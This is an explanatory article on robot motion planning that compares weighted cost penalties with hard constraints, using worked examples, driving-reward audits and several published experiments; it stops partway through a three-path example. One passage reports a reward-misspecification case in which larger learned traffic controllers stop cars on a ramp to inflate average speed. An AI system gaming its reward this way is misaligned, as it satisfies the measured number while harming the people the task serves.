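# Hard constraints as a remedy for misspecified cost functions in robot motion planning, and their limits

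## What are cost functions, penalties and hard constraints in motion planning?

Motion planning is the branch of robotics that computes how a machine should move, such as how a delivery robot gets from a lift to a hospital ward, how an arm reaches into a shelf, or how a car changes lanes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) places it in the last stage of a "see, think, act" cycle. Sensors supply measurements, software turns these into an estimate of the surroundings and a decision about what to do, and the planner turns the decision into a movement the robot can carry out. Feedback controllers then drive the motors to follow that movement closely. In the book's example of a small drone, the planner runs about ten times a second and the flight controller about 200 times.

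There are usually many ways to get to the same place, so a planner needs a rule for comparing them. The common rule is a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to each candidate movement. The planner returns the movement with the lowest number it can find. If the people who write the formula leave out or undervalue something that matters, an unsafe movement can get the lowest number. A better search algorithm will then only find that movement more reliably. One proposed remedy is to forbid unsafe movements with hard constraints instead of discouraging them through the cost function.

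### One planning problem, two ways to write it

A trajectory is the sequence of positions, speeds and control commands that a robot plans or follows. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, write it as a list x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁ and so on, where xₖ is the state of the robot at step k (its position and speed, for instance) and uₖ is the command at that step. Only the commands are open to choice. The states follow from them through a dynamics model, which is the planner's prediction of how the robot and its surroundings respond to commands:

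xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

For a wheeled robot, f can be little more than "new position equals old position plus speed times the length of the time step". But f can also include other people. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Crowd*, built a planner for busy indoor spaces that predicts pedestrians together with the robot, so changing the robot's planned path changes the predicted paths of the people near it. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, notes that a whole sequence of vectors can be stacked into a single long vector. Planning then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem of finding the vector of commands with the lowest cost.

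Write τ for a trajectory and J(τ) for its task cost, such as travel time or energy. In the penalty form, the problem is:

minimise J(τ) + w₁P₁(τ) + … + wₘPₘ(τ)

Each P is a soft penalty, a term that grows when the trajectory does something undesirable, and each w is a weight that sets how much that term counts relative to the others. *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni et al., 2026) used a cost of this kind for robots that shared a 3.5 m by 3.5 m workspace with two people. It sums three weighted terms: the squared distance to the goal, intrusions into personal space, and violations of the workspace boundary.

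In the constrained form, the problem is:

minimise J(τ) subject to gᵢ(τ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

Each inequality is a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable trajectory must meet, whatever its cost. A trajectory that meets all of them is feasible, and the feasible set is the set of all such trajectories. The cost function ranks trajectories within that set but does not determine which ones belong to it. *Selection of Input Primitives for the Generalized Label Correcting Method* (2016) gives a typical list of conditions: a feasible trajectory obeys the dynamics, starts from the robot's actual state, stays in free space throughout and ends in the goal region.

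A penalty adds to the total cost when a requirement is violated, so a planner can still choose a trajectory that violates it if the other cost terms fall by enough. A hard constraint rules out that trajectory however low its cost. In their paper on *PlaCo*, a software framework for robot control, Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues (2025) define hard constraints as ones that "must be satisfied exactly", and add that the problem has no solution if these constraints contradict one another.

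In *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC*, Sathya, Sopasakis and colleagues (2019) formulated the same steering problem with hard constraints and with penalties. In the constrained version, the vehicle's position must lie outside every obstacle at every step. The penalty version replaces this requirement with a weighted term in the cost function that is zero outside the obstacle and positive inside it. They say this softening is common practice because modelling errors and disturbances can make it impossible for any trajectory to satisfy the hard constraints. Their softened problem still treats the dynamics model and the limits on the commands as hard constraints.

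Most planners combine hard constraints and weighted costs. Trepella and colleagues constrain the robot's speed but treat closeness to people, and even to obstacles, as a weighted cost. *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for construction sites that has both hard and soft zones. It marks a hard zone, such as wet concrete, as occupied space, like a wall. A cell of floor in a soft zone costs five times as much as usual, and the robot may cross it when the way round is too long. In the driving planner *Mosaic* (2026), comfort has a weight of 2, progress 5 and time to collision 7, but the total score is also multiplied by several safety scores, so a zero on any of them reduces the trajectory's whole score to zero.

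The same requirement can take different forms. According to *Motion planning in high-dimensional spaces* (2018), collision avoidance may appear as a cost or as an inequality constraint, depending on the optimisation technique. This means engineers often choose the form that suits the solver, and a reader cannot assume that a planner treats a serious hazard as a hard limit.

### A robot, a person and two rooms

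Suppose a robot has to cross room A, where a person is standing. The direct path takes 10 s, and for 2 s of that the robot is within 1 m of the person. A detour takes 14 s and never comes that close. The distance is a plausible one: *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025), on evaluating robots among people, treats 1 m of free space as roughly the boundary of personal space. The designer writes:

cost = time + w × seconds within 1 m

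Planners in use have similar cost functions. *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2025) adds a social cost, multiplied by w, to the ordinary cost of travel. Cutting a queue, for instance, incurs a social cost. Time spent close to people is also a standard measure of robot behavior around people. The test bed *RESONATE* (2026) records the percentage of a run that the robot spends in each of several zones around the nearest person.

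The direct path has a cost of 10 + 2w and the detour has a cost of 14, so the planner chooses the detour when w is above 2. The designer tries a weight of 3, sees the robot go around the person, and stops tuning. Room B has the same direct path, but furniture lengthens the detour to 20 s, so the planner chooses the detour there only when w is above 5.

| Path | Time | Seconds within 1 m | Cost with w = 3 | Meets "never within 1 m" |
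|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, direct | 10 s | 2 | 16 | no |
| Room A, detour | 14 s | 0 | 14 | yes |
| Room B, direct | 10 s | 2 | 16 | no |
| Room B, detour | 20 s | 0 | 20 | yes |

With the weight from room A, the robot in room B goes straight past the person. The hard constraint "never within 1 m" leaves only the detour in both rooms, without any tuning.

The weight sets how many seconds of extra travel the planner will accept to avoid one second near the person. At w = 3, it will accept up to three. The planner chooses the detour when the weight exceeds the detour's extra time divided by the seconds of closeness it avoids, and this ratio depends on the room. A successful test in room A therefore shows only that the weight is above 2. The weight could be 3, which fails in room B, or 6, which succeeds there.

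Whether the robot's behaviour in room B is a mistake depends on what the designer wants. A designer who would accept two seconds of closeness to save ten seconds of travel has chosen a good weight, and the constraint is too strict for them. A cost function is misspecified when it differs from what its designer wants in some situation the robot can encounter. The example assumes the designer wants the robot to keep its distance in both rooms.

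Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe tuning as a cycle in which a change to the reward function (a cost function with the sign reversed) corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment and breaks it in another. Their example is a home robot that must stay clear of furniture, stay farther from fragile things and keep a comfortable distance from a person. In their user studies, participants either tuned one reward function for all the environments together or wrote a separate one for each environment, and an algorithm combined them. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average, and its shortfall against the intended reward was 69.8% smaller in environments outside the design set.

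A simulation by Mehrdad and colleagues is even closer to the example of the two rooms. They tuned a cost function with 37 weighted terms for a seven-jointed robot arm and one arrangement of four boxes, then moved the boxes and the target. With the weights unchanged, the planner produced a trajectory that hit the obstacles. This is a single case from a paper about learning weights from demonstrations, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

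### Wrong weight, missing term, wrong quantity

The weight of 3 in room B is an example of a cost function that contains the right terms in the wrong proportions. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies a simulated agent that must reach a goal while respecting side requirements, reports that the agent ignores the requirements when their weights are too low and neglects the goal when they are too high. The search for values in between grows quickly with the number of requirements. Trying seven values for each weight, as the paper does, means seven combinations for one requirement and 343 for three.

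A cost function can also lack a term altogether. If the designer had tested the robot only in empty rooms and written "cost = time", the robot would take the direct path in both room A and room B, and there would be no weight to raise. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives a well-known example in which a designer, Alice, rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths. The environments she considered contained no lava, so her reward function does not mention it, and the robot later drives into some. In effect, anything the formula omits has zero cost, so an optimiser will use it freely whenever that lowers the total. *OptArgus* (2026), a catalogue of the errors that language models make when they write optimisation problems, gives the example of a staffing model with no cost for dismissals, where the solver may repeatedly fire and rehire workers to adjust capacity.

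Finally, a term can be present and sensibly weighted but measure the wrong quantity. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated traffic on a highway with a merging lane and trained a controller for some of the cars. The true aim included short commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

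*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner with the same fault in the task cost itself. The cost was the distance to the goal in a learned model's internal representation, which tracked the real distance only at short range. The planner succeeded every time when the goal was less than 60 units away, 37% of the time between 60 and 100 units, and 6% between 100 and 140. In 26 of 37 failures, it ended farther from the goal than it started.

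Pan and colleagues classify these errors a little differently, as wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope. An example of wrong scope is a city that monitors speeds only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. They have no separate category for missing terms, so a pandemic policy that ignores political cost counts as a wrong concept. For motion planning it is more useful to treat missing terms separately, because they need a different repair. Raising a weight can correct one that is too low, but it cannot supply a missing term. When a term measures the wrong quantity, raising its weight can make the robot's behavior worse. Suppose the designer of the two-room robot had rewarded a large average distance from the person over the whole trip. A path that brushes past the person and then runs down a long empty corridor could score better than one that stays 1.5 m away throughout,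 and a higher weight would increase the difference.

A hard constraint has no weight to set, so it avoids errors in the weight. But someone still has to think of the constraint and choose what it measures. For example, a limit on average distance from the person would still let the robot brush past them, just as the reward does.

### Replanning and learning

The choice between penalties and constraints arises in every method that optimises movement. Trajectory optimisation computes a whole movement at once. Model predictive control optimises the movement over a short horizon, carries out the beginning of the plan, measures the new state and plans again. Trepella and colleagues repeat this cycle 20 times a second. Their robot executes the first velocity command of each plan, and the rest serves as the starting guess for the next. The robots of Stratton and colleagues planned 4.8 s ahead, in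 12 steps of 0.4 s.

A reinforcement learning algorithm optimises beforehand, using trial and error to train a policy that maximises a reward function. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. The simplest way to discourage unsafe behaviour is a negative reward, which is a soft penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such penalties rarely provide guarantees, and recommends separating what the designer wants from what must not happen.

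The standard framework for that separation is the constrained Markov decision process, which *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, credits to Altman (1999). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds a cost c and a limit d. The task is to find the policy that solves:

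maximise E[Σ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ)] subject to E[Σ γᵏ c(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ d

E is the average over all random outcomes, and Σ is the sum over all time steps k. "Cost" now has a different meaning, because c is counted separately against a budget d instead of being part of the number to minimise. There can be several such costs, and each adds to the work of training because it needs its own critic, a network that estimates future costs. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out this requirement and notes that standard software does not provide for it.

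A limit on an average is weaker than a hard constraint. Let c count the seconds within 1 m of the person, and suppose d is 0.5 and there is no discounting. A policy that takes the direct path on one crossing in four and the detour on the rest spends an average of half a second near the person. It stays within the budget even though a quarter of its crossings break the rule "never within 1 m". *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that, in general, this framework does not prohibit individual violations and gives only statistical guarantees. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the limit becomes hard when d equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which researchers usually set at zero. Because c is never negative, its average can be zero only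 if no crossing comes too close.

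## Do hard constraints stop unsafe motion that tuned penalties allow?

Hard constraints often stop unsafe motion that tuned penalties allow, although penalties with well-chosen weights have matched them in some experiments. Engineers don't always choose those weights well. In published rewards for self-driving cars, the penalty for a crash has usually been far too small to reflect people's real preferences. In direct comparisons, hard constraints prevented violations that some penalties allowed, but they also left some robots standing still.

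### The price of a crash in published driving rewards

Like the weight in the two-room example, a driving reward sets an exchange rate, in this case between completed trips and crashes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, showed how to calculate it without training a car. They compare a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. If the reward function ranks them the same way, there is some probability of arriving, p, at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked. This is the indifference point, and it solves:

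G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

G is the total reward for a whole drive. The more heavily a function counts crashes, the closer p is to 1.

Take the reward that Isele and colleagues (2018) used to train a car to get through intersections. It subtracts 0.01 for every step of 0.2 s, subtracts 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a good crossing takes 4 s and covers about 20 m. The totals are then:

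- Arriving takes 20 steps, so the total is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Crashing halfway takes 10 steps, so the total is −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Staying parked until the time limit of 20 s takes 100 steps, so the total is −1.

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835, so a car that completes about five crossings for every crash scores the same as a parked one. Those five crossings, plus the half-crossing that ends in the crash, add up to 110 m, so under this reward a car that crashes every 120 m scores higher than a parked one.

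Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them in detail. They could estimate the three totals for nine. In seven of the nine, crashing had a higher total than staying parked, so the reward favours driving however likely a crash is. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward function gives 1 for each metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracts 0.00002 for total damage to the car, which cancels out a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash halfway along a 1 km route scores 501, while staying parked scores 0.

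The most cautious of the nine rewards, designed for driving among pedestrians, had an indifference point of about one collision per kilometre. That is about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Their estimate is rough because they multiplied the age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for alcohol, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

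The obvious fix is a larger penalty. Raising the intersection reward's requirement to 2,000 km between crashes, about the rate for drunk teenagers, would mean increasing its collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. Designers have a reason to avoid such large penalties, because a car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer could start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, but they didn't test this. They also suggest expressing every term in money. For instance, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which would give designers more than intuition on which to base the collision term.

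The audit covers reward functions, not the behaviour of the cars trained on them. A crash usually ends the trip, and the car loses any reward it would have earned afterwards, so a trained car may crash much less often than its indifference point would permit. Several of the totals also rest on assumed route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. Still, all eight research groups that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory, a process that gives little protection against errors of this size.

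Later reviews found much the same practice. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) reports that most driving papers simply add the reward terms together, and that many others tune the weights by hand. The simplest safety term is a fixed deduction for any collision, so a scrape at low speed gets the same deduction as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The papers deducted more the further the car exceeded the speed limit, and none enforced the limit as a hard constraint. None adjusted the reward to the driving context, although the right balance between progress and caution differs between a motorway and a residential street.

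*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the reward terms used in work in the CARLA simulator. More than a dozen papers penalise speed, and others penalise a short time to collision or jerky movement. One term gives a small bonus for every time step without a collision, even if the car is parked.

Recent penalties are not obviously better. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal earns 1, each collision subtracts 0.75, and the drive continues after a collision. A simulated car that hits another and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for never moving. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving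 the road. The paper presents a safe-learning method, and such methods can limit risk separately from the reward, so these penalties may not be the only restraint on the car.

### A lane with a forbidden disk across it

In *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) compared penalties with hard constraints on a small problem that they designed to force a choice. A simulated robot has to follow a lane to a goal, but a forbidden disk wider than the lane lies across it. To reach the goal, the robot must either cut through the disk or leave the lane. The planner sets the robot's velocity directly, so the robot can always stop where it is.

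All the planners in the comparison use the cross-entropy method. In each round, it draws 1,200 sequences of eight commands from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, and fits the next round's distribution to the best 24. After ten rounds, the robot carries out four commands and plans again. The planners differ only in how they rank the sequences.

Two of them use a weighted score:

score = −(final distance to goal) + w₁ × (clearance from the disk) + w₂ × (clearance from the lane's edge)

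The planner rescales each term by its spread among the current candidates, then adds the terms together. One version gives both clearances the same weight, and the other weights them separately.

Another planner, which Wen and Topcu published in 2021, treats both rules as hard constraints. While too few sequences meet both rules, it ignores the goal and ranks the sequences by how badly they break the rules. Once enough sequences meet both, it ranks the ones that do by their progress towards the goal.

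The researchers' own planner, TierCEM, applies the requirements in strict order, which is known as a lexicographic ordering: no gain on a lower item can make up for a loss on a higher one. Suppose the order is progress, then the disk, then the lane. TierCEM discards every sequence that makes no progress. From the remainder it discards those that enter the disk, and then those that leave the lane. If a filter would discard everything that is left, the planner keeps that group and picks the sequences that break the rule least. In symbols, let mₙ(k) be the margin by which sequence k meets requirement n, positive if it meets it. Filter n keeps the set:

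Kₙ = {k in Kₙ₋₁ : mₙ(k) > 0}

If Kₙ is empty, the planner ranks the members of Kₙ₋₁ by mₙ. All of them meet requirements 1 to n − 1, so the planner never enters the disk to stay closer to the lane.

Each planner made 20 runs. These are the results when keeping off the disk mattered more than staying in the lane:

| Planner | Reached the goal | Entered the disk | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight of 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
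| Shared weight of 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Shared weight of 2 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Shared weight of 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate weights, 0.5 for the disk and 0.02 for the lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both rules as hard constraints | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict priorities (TierCEM) | 20 | 0 | 20 |

No shared weight tested got the robot to the goal without entering the disk. With weights from 0.05 to 2, the robot reached the goal and entered the disk in every run, and raising the weight within that range made it leave the lane more often. At 0.5, it broke both rules in 12 runs, although breaking one would have been enough. At 5, it mostly stayed away from the goal.

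Some of this failure probably happened because the weighted planners average clearance over the whole plan and keep rewarding extra clearance after the robot has met the rule. A plan can therefore cross a corner of the disk and offset that by staying well clear at other times. The limit on average distance from a person had the same flaw. TierCEM instead scores a plan by its worst step. The experiment didn't test the more common kind of penalty, which is zero whenever the robot meets the rule, so it doesn't show how well that kind would have worked.

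Separate weights in a ratio of 25 to 1 did as well as strict priorities on every count in the table, and did so again when the researchers reversed the order and put the lane first. Finding weights that protected the disk was easy. With the disk's weight at 0.5, lowering the lane's from 0.5 to 0.35 was enough to keep the robot out of the disk in all 20 runs, and the robot arrived in 19. Protecting the lane took a much larger ratio, and tuning the weights for the disk would have given a designer little warning of this. At 5 to 1 the robot left the lane in 6 runs, at 2.5 to 1 in 15, and at 1.4 to 1 in all 20.

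TierCEM has no weights to tune, but its other settings affect its results. The researchers reduced the variance of the initial distribution from 1 to 0.75 in a smaller test with five runs per setting. The robot then reached the goal in only two runs with the disk first and in none with the lane first. When they kept that variance but let the robot carry out all eight commands before planning again, it reached the goal in all five runs with the disk first but entered the disk in four of them. Changing the layout also caused a few failures. The robot broke the higher-priority rule in 2 of 10 runs with two overlapping disks, and in 1 of 10 runs in a narrower lane with the lane first. The filters can only choose among the sequences that the planner draws, so if all of those enter the disk, the robot follows one of them.

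The planner with two hard constraints never violated them, but it also never reached the goal. TierCEM did the same when the researchers put progress last. That result should suit a designer who would rather have the robot wait for help than enter the disk, but it is a failure if the disk is a patch of wet floor and the robot is carrying urgent medicine. The constraints rule out both ways through and don't specify which constraint the designer would give up first.

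Waiting also requires a robot that can stop. In another version of the task, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues gave the robot momentum, so its commands were accelerations, and started it 1.6 units from the disk. With a maximum braking rate of 1.2, a robot moving at speed s needs a distance of s²/2.4 to stop. At a speed of 1.4 it needed 0.82 units and stayed clear. At 2.0 it needed 1.67 units and clipped the edge, and at 3.0 it went 1.32 units into the disk, which had a radius of 1.4. Avoiding the disk had the highest priority in every run, but at the two higher speeds no safe sequence of commands existed when planning began.

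### Pushing a block past an obstacle

The same researchers repeated the comparison on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The tool has to stay in a lane and out of a forbidden zone. There is a narrow way to do both, so the planner doesn't have to break a rule in this version. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Planner | Final distance from target | Time in forbidden zone | Time outside lane |
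|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight of 0.5 | 17 pixels | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Separate weights, 0.5 for the zone and 0.02 for the lane | 15 pixels | 1.2% | 71.7% |
| Both rules as hard constraints | 21 pixels | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Strict priorities, zone before lane | 21 pixels | 0.5% | 64.8% |

This is the study's clearest result in favour of hard constraints. The constraints kept almost all of the movement within both rules, and the differences in accuracy are small next to the variation between runs. The shared weight let the tool spend about a fifth of its time in the forbidden zone. Strict priorities protected the zone, but the tool unnecessarily left the lane most of the time. Progress was the top priority, so before considering the lane, the planner had already discarded sequences that paused or took a longer route.

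The advantage shrank as the task got harder. When the researchers moved the target farther away in two stages, the average error with hard constraints rose from 21 pixels to 56 and then 88. With strict priorities, the average error at the farthest target was 31 pixels, but the tool was outside the lane more than half the time.

They then replaced the exact simulator with a learned model that predicts the future from camera images, and trained a small network to predict whether a movement would break each rule. Hard constraints still kept violations below 2%, but the block ended an average of 105 pixels from the target. When avoiding the zone came first, the tool spent 10.4% of its time there under strict priorities and 12.0% under weights of 0.5 and 0.02, a difference too small to mean much with 20 runs. When staying in the lane came first, strict priorities reduced lane violations to 3.2%,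 compared with 26.4% under weights, but the block finished 45 pixels from the target instead of 15.

This version also gives some evidence about reusing weights. With the zone weight at 0.5, lowering the lane weight from 0.1 to 0.02 cut the time in the forbidden zone from 30.0% to 12.0%. In a second Push-T task, where the rules were to avoid an obstacle and stay inside the workspace, the best weights tested were 0.5 and 0.1. Reusing them on the first task would have more than doubled the time in the forbidden zone, compared with 0.5 and 0.02. Using 0.5 and 0.02 on the second task did much less harm, raising the time outside the workspace from 29.2% to 34.8% and making almost no difference to obstacle avoidance.

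The planners with hard constraints violated their constraints in the second task too, spending about 20% of the time outside the workspace and 9% to 10% in the obstacle. The weighted planners spent more time outside the workspace, 27% to 29%, but left the block closer to the target, about 17 pixels away instead of 26. The planner enforces a hard constraint on the movement it predicts, and the real movement can differ. In a separate test, an error in the dynamics model alone caused violations.

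### Joint limits on a robot arm

A constraint works best when the robot can calculate exactly which commands are safe. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, studied a case like this. Each joint of a robot arm has limits on its position, speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. At every decision, their method works out the lowest and highest acceleration that the joint can safely have next. A neural network then outputs a number m between −1 and 1, and the method converts it to an acceleration within that range:

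a = a_min + (1 + m)/2 × (a_max − a_min)

An output of −1 gives the lowest safe acceleration and an output of 1 gives the highest, so the network cannot produce an unsafe one. A joint close to its position limit might be able to keep accelerating for another tenth of a second without breaking any limit, but then be unable to stop in time. The method also excludes such accelerations from the range, so there is always at least one safe choice at the next decision.

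Kiemel and Kröger compared this with two penalties in simulation. The task was to move all seven joints as fast as possible, which rewards working close to the limits. One penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a position or speed limit. They call this a hard penalty, but it changes the reward and is not a hard constraint. The other penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed 50% of a limit. They generated 1,000 movements with each trained network. Average speed is reported relative to the limit.

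| Method | Decisions per second | Movements that broke a limit | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits | 240 | 0.0% | 0.91 |
| Gradual penalty | 240 | 8.0% | 0.51 |
| Zero reward at a violation | 240 | 52.7% | 0.71 |
| Enforced limits | 20 | 0.0% | 0.88 |
| Gradual penalty | 20 | 1.2% | 0.44 |
| Zero reward at a violation | 20 | 41.5% | 0.58 |

The enforced limits produced the safest and fastest movement. The gradual penalty slowed the arm because it penalized even permitted movements in the upper half of the range, where the best solution lies. Zero reward left movement within the range unpenalized, but breaking a limit lost only the reward for that moment, and some joints reached more than one and a half times their maximum speed.

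The experiment tested only two penalty designs and didn't vary their strength, so a different design or strength might have worked better. The limits were also an unusually easy kind of constraint, because an arm's own joint positions and speeds are simple to predict, while its distance to a person depends on what the person does. Still, the results show that a constraint need not make a robot slower, though designers might expect it to. A penalty has to apply either before the robot reaches a limit or after it crosses one, and here both designs slowed the arm more than the hard limit did.

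*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a compromise between hard constraints and tuned penalties for walking robots. Its penalty is inactive until a quantity reaches 70% of its limit, then rises smoothly towards a fixed maximum at the limit. The robot is therefore penalized before it exceeds the limit, but can use more of the permitted range without penalty than if the penalty started at 50%. The 70% threshold is another setting that designers have to choose.

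### Letting the algorithm choose the weights

In reinforcement learning, the alternative to a hand-set penalty is often a penalty whose weight the algorithm sets. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tested both in a video game. The agent had to reach a goal, look at a marker at least 90% of the time, and stay out of lava and keep some energy in reserve at least 99% of the time.

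With only the marker requirement, every weight in the search satisfied it, and many also gave good navigation. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of the 49 combinations of weights met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. Lava made the search difficult because it lay in the agent's way, so avoiding it conflicted with reaching the goal quickly, while looking at a marker hardly interfered with walking.

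For comparison, they wrote the requirements as limits in a constrained Markov decision process and trained the agent on the reward:

r(x, u) − λ₁c₁(x, u) − … − λₘcₘ(x, u)

This has the same form as a penalty, but each λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts until the constraint is met. Each cost c is 1 when the agent breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise, so its average is the rate of violations. The algorithm raises the multiplier when this rate is above the limit and lowers it towards zero when the rate is below. The designer has to supply an acceptable rate, such as 1% of the time in lava, instead of guessing how many points to deduct for each second in lava.

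The agent met each requirement when given one at a time. When given five at once, it met them all but failed at the task, much like the robot that stopped in front of the disk. The researchers then added success as a constraint, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of attempts. With that constraint, it met all the requirements and completed the task. An agent with four requirements also succeeded on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground.

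The comparison isn't exact, because each run in the search for weights lasted 3 million steps, while training with five requirements took 10 million. Some of the failed combinations of weights might have improved with more time. Still, the whole search for three weights used about a billion steps and found no combination that worked. Because the constraints limit average rates, the experiment is evidence that constraints are easier to specify than weights, but weaker evidence that they can prevent every violation.

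### Cases where penalties did as well or better

However, a method with constraints in its definition can be worse at meeting them than a penalty method. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) cites a benchmark on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety limits. In that benchmark, penalty methods found controllers that did useful work within the limits. They outperformed constrained policy optimization, a leading algorithm that tries to satisfy the constraint, at least approximately, at each policy update.

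The successful penalties may have had weights that the algorithm adjusted, because *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* cites the same benchmark as evidence for Lagrangian methods. If so, the result favours one method of solving a constrained problem over another, and doesn't support choosing weights by hand. Massiani and colleagues say that controllers trained with ordinary penalties often perform well, and that engineers frequently use them on real machines.

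*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports a clearer success for a fixed penalty weight. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained with a fixed penalty met its constraints throughout learning. A robot trained only on the main reward met none of them. It tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 85% probability of a violation. The researchers had searched a grid of settings for each method and kept those with high rewards and few violations, so the penalty had been carefully tuned for that task.

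Comparisons with an untuned or missing penalty are much less informative. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) used constraints to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. It spent up to ten times less time outside its softer limits than a robot trained without constraints, and it never broke the hard ones. The constraints therefore had an effect, but a well-tuned penalty might have had the same one.

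Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found a problem with combining constraints and penalties. Their algorithm enforces a limit by ending some training attempts early when the robot breaks it, which reduces the robot's expected future reward. If the reward includes penalties, however, ending early also reduces future penalties, so breaking a limit can partly cancel a penalty for something else, such as using too much power. They avoided this by rewriting each penalty as a reward that is never negative, so that ending early always lowers the expected reward.

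### Evidence from physical robots

Most of these comparisons took place in simulation, where collisions do no damage and researchers can repeat a run thousands of times. Kiemel and Kröger transferred one of their policies to a real arm, which balanced a ball on a plate while following a set path, but they ran the comparison with penalties entirely in simulation.

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further by training a robot with five constraints and no hand-written reward function. The algorithm adjusted the weight on each constraint during training. One constraint covered falling down and another the robot's final pose. The weight on falling settled quickly because the robot learned to stay upright early. Other constraints were harder, and the trained policy didn't meet all of them perfectly, but it still completed the task on the real robot. The paper says that a suitable reward function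 might also exist, and that the experiment shows only that one is difficult to write. Testing this physically would require running both the constrained policy and one trained with an equally carefully tuned penalty on the same robot.

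## Can a large enough penalty do the work of a constraint?

A large enough penalty can often replace a constraint if it applies only to violations, so that a trajectory that obeys the rule is not penalised. If it applies to the whole quantity that the rule limits, it can fail at every weight. Some published results look contradictory because both methods are called penalties. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some finite penalty on failure gives the same behaviour as a constraint, and so does any larger one. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that no fixed weight on the whole quantity solves a simple problem with one constraint.

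### Three paths and a limit of two seconds

Suppose a robot has to cross a hall that contains a restricted zone, and the rule allows it at most 2 s in the zone on each trip. It has three paths to choose from:

| Path | Travel time | Time in zone | Cost with weight w on all time in the zone | Cost with weight w on time beyond 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 4 s | 10 + 4w | 10 + 2w |
| B | 13 s | 2 s | 13 + 2w | 13 |
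| C | 15 s | 0 s | 15 | 15 |

A hard constraint rules out A, so the planner takes B, the faster of the other two.

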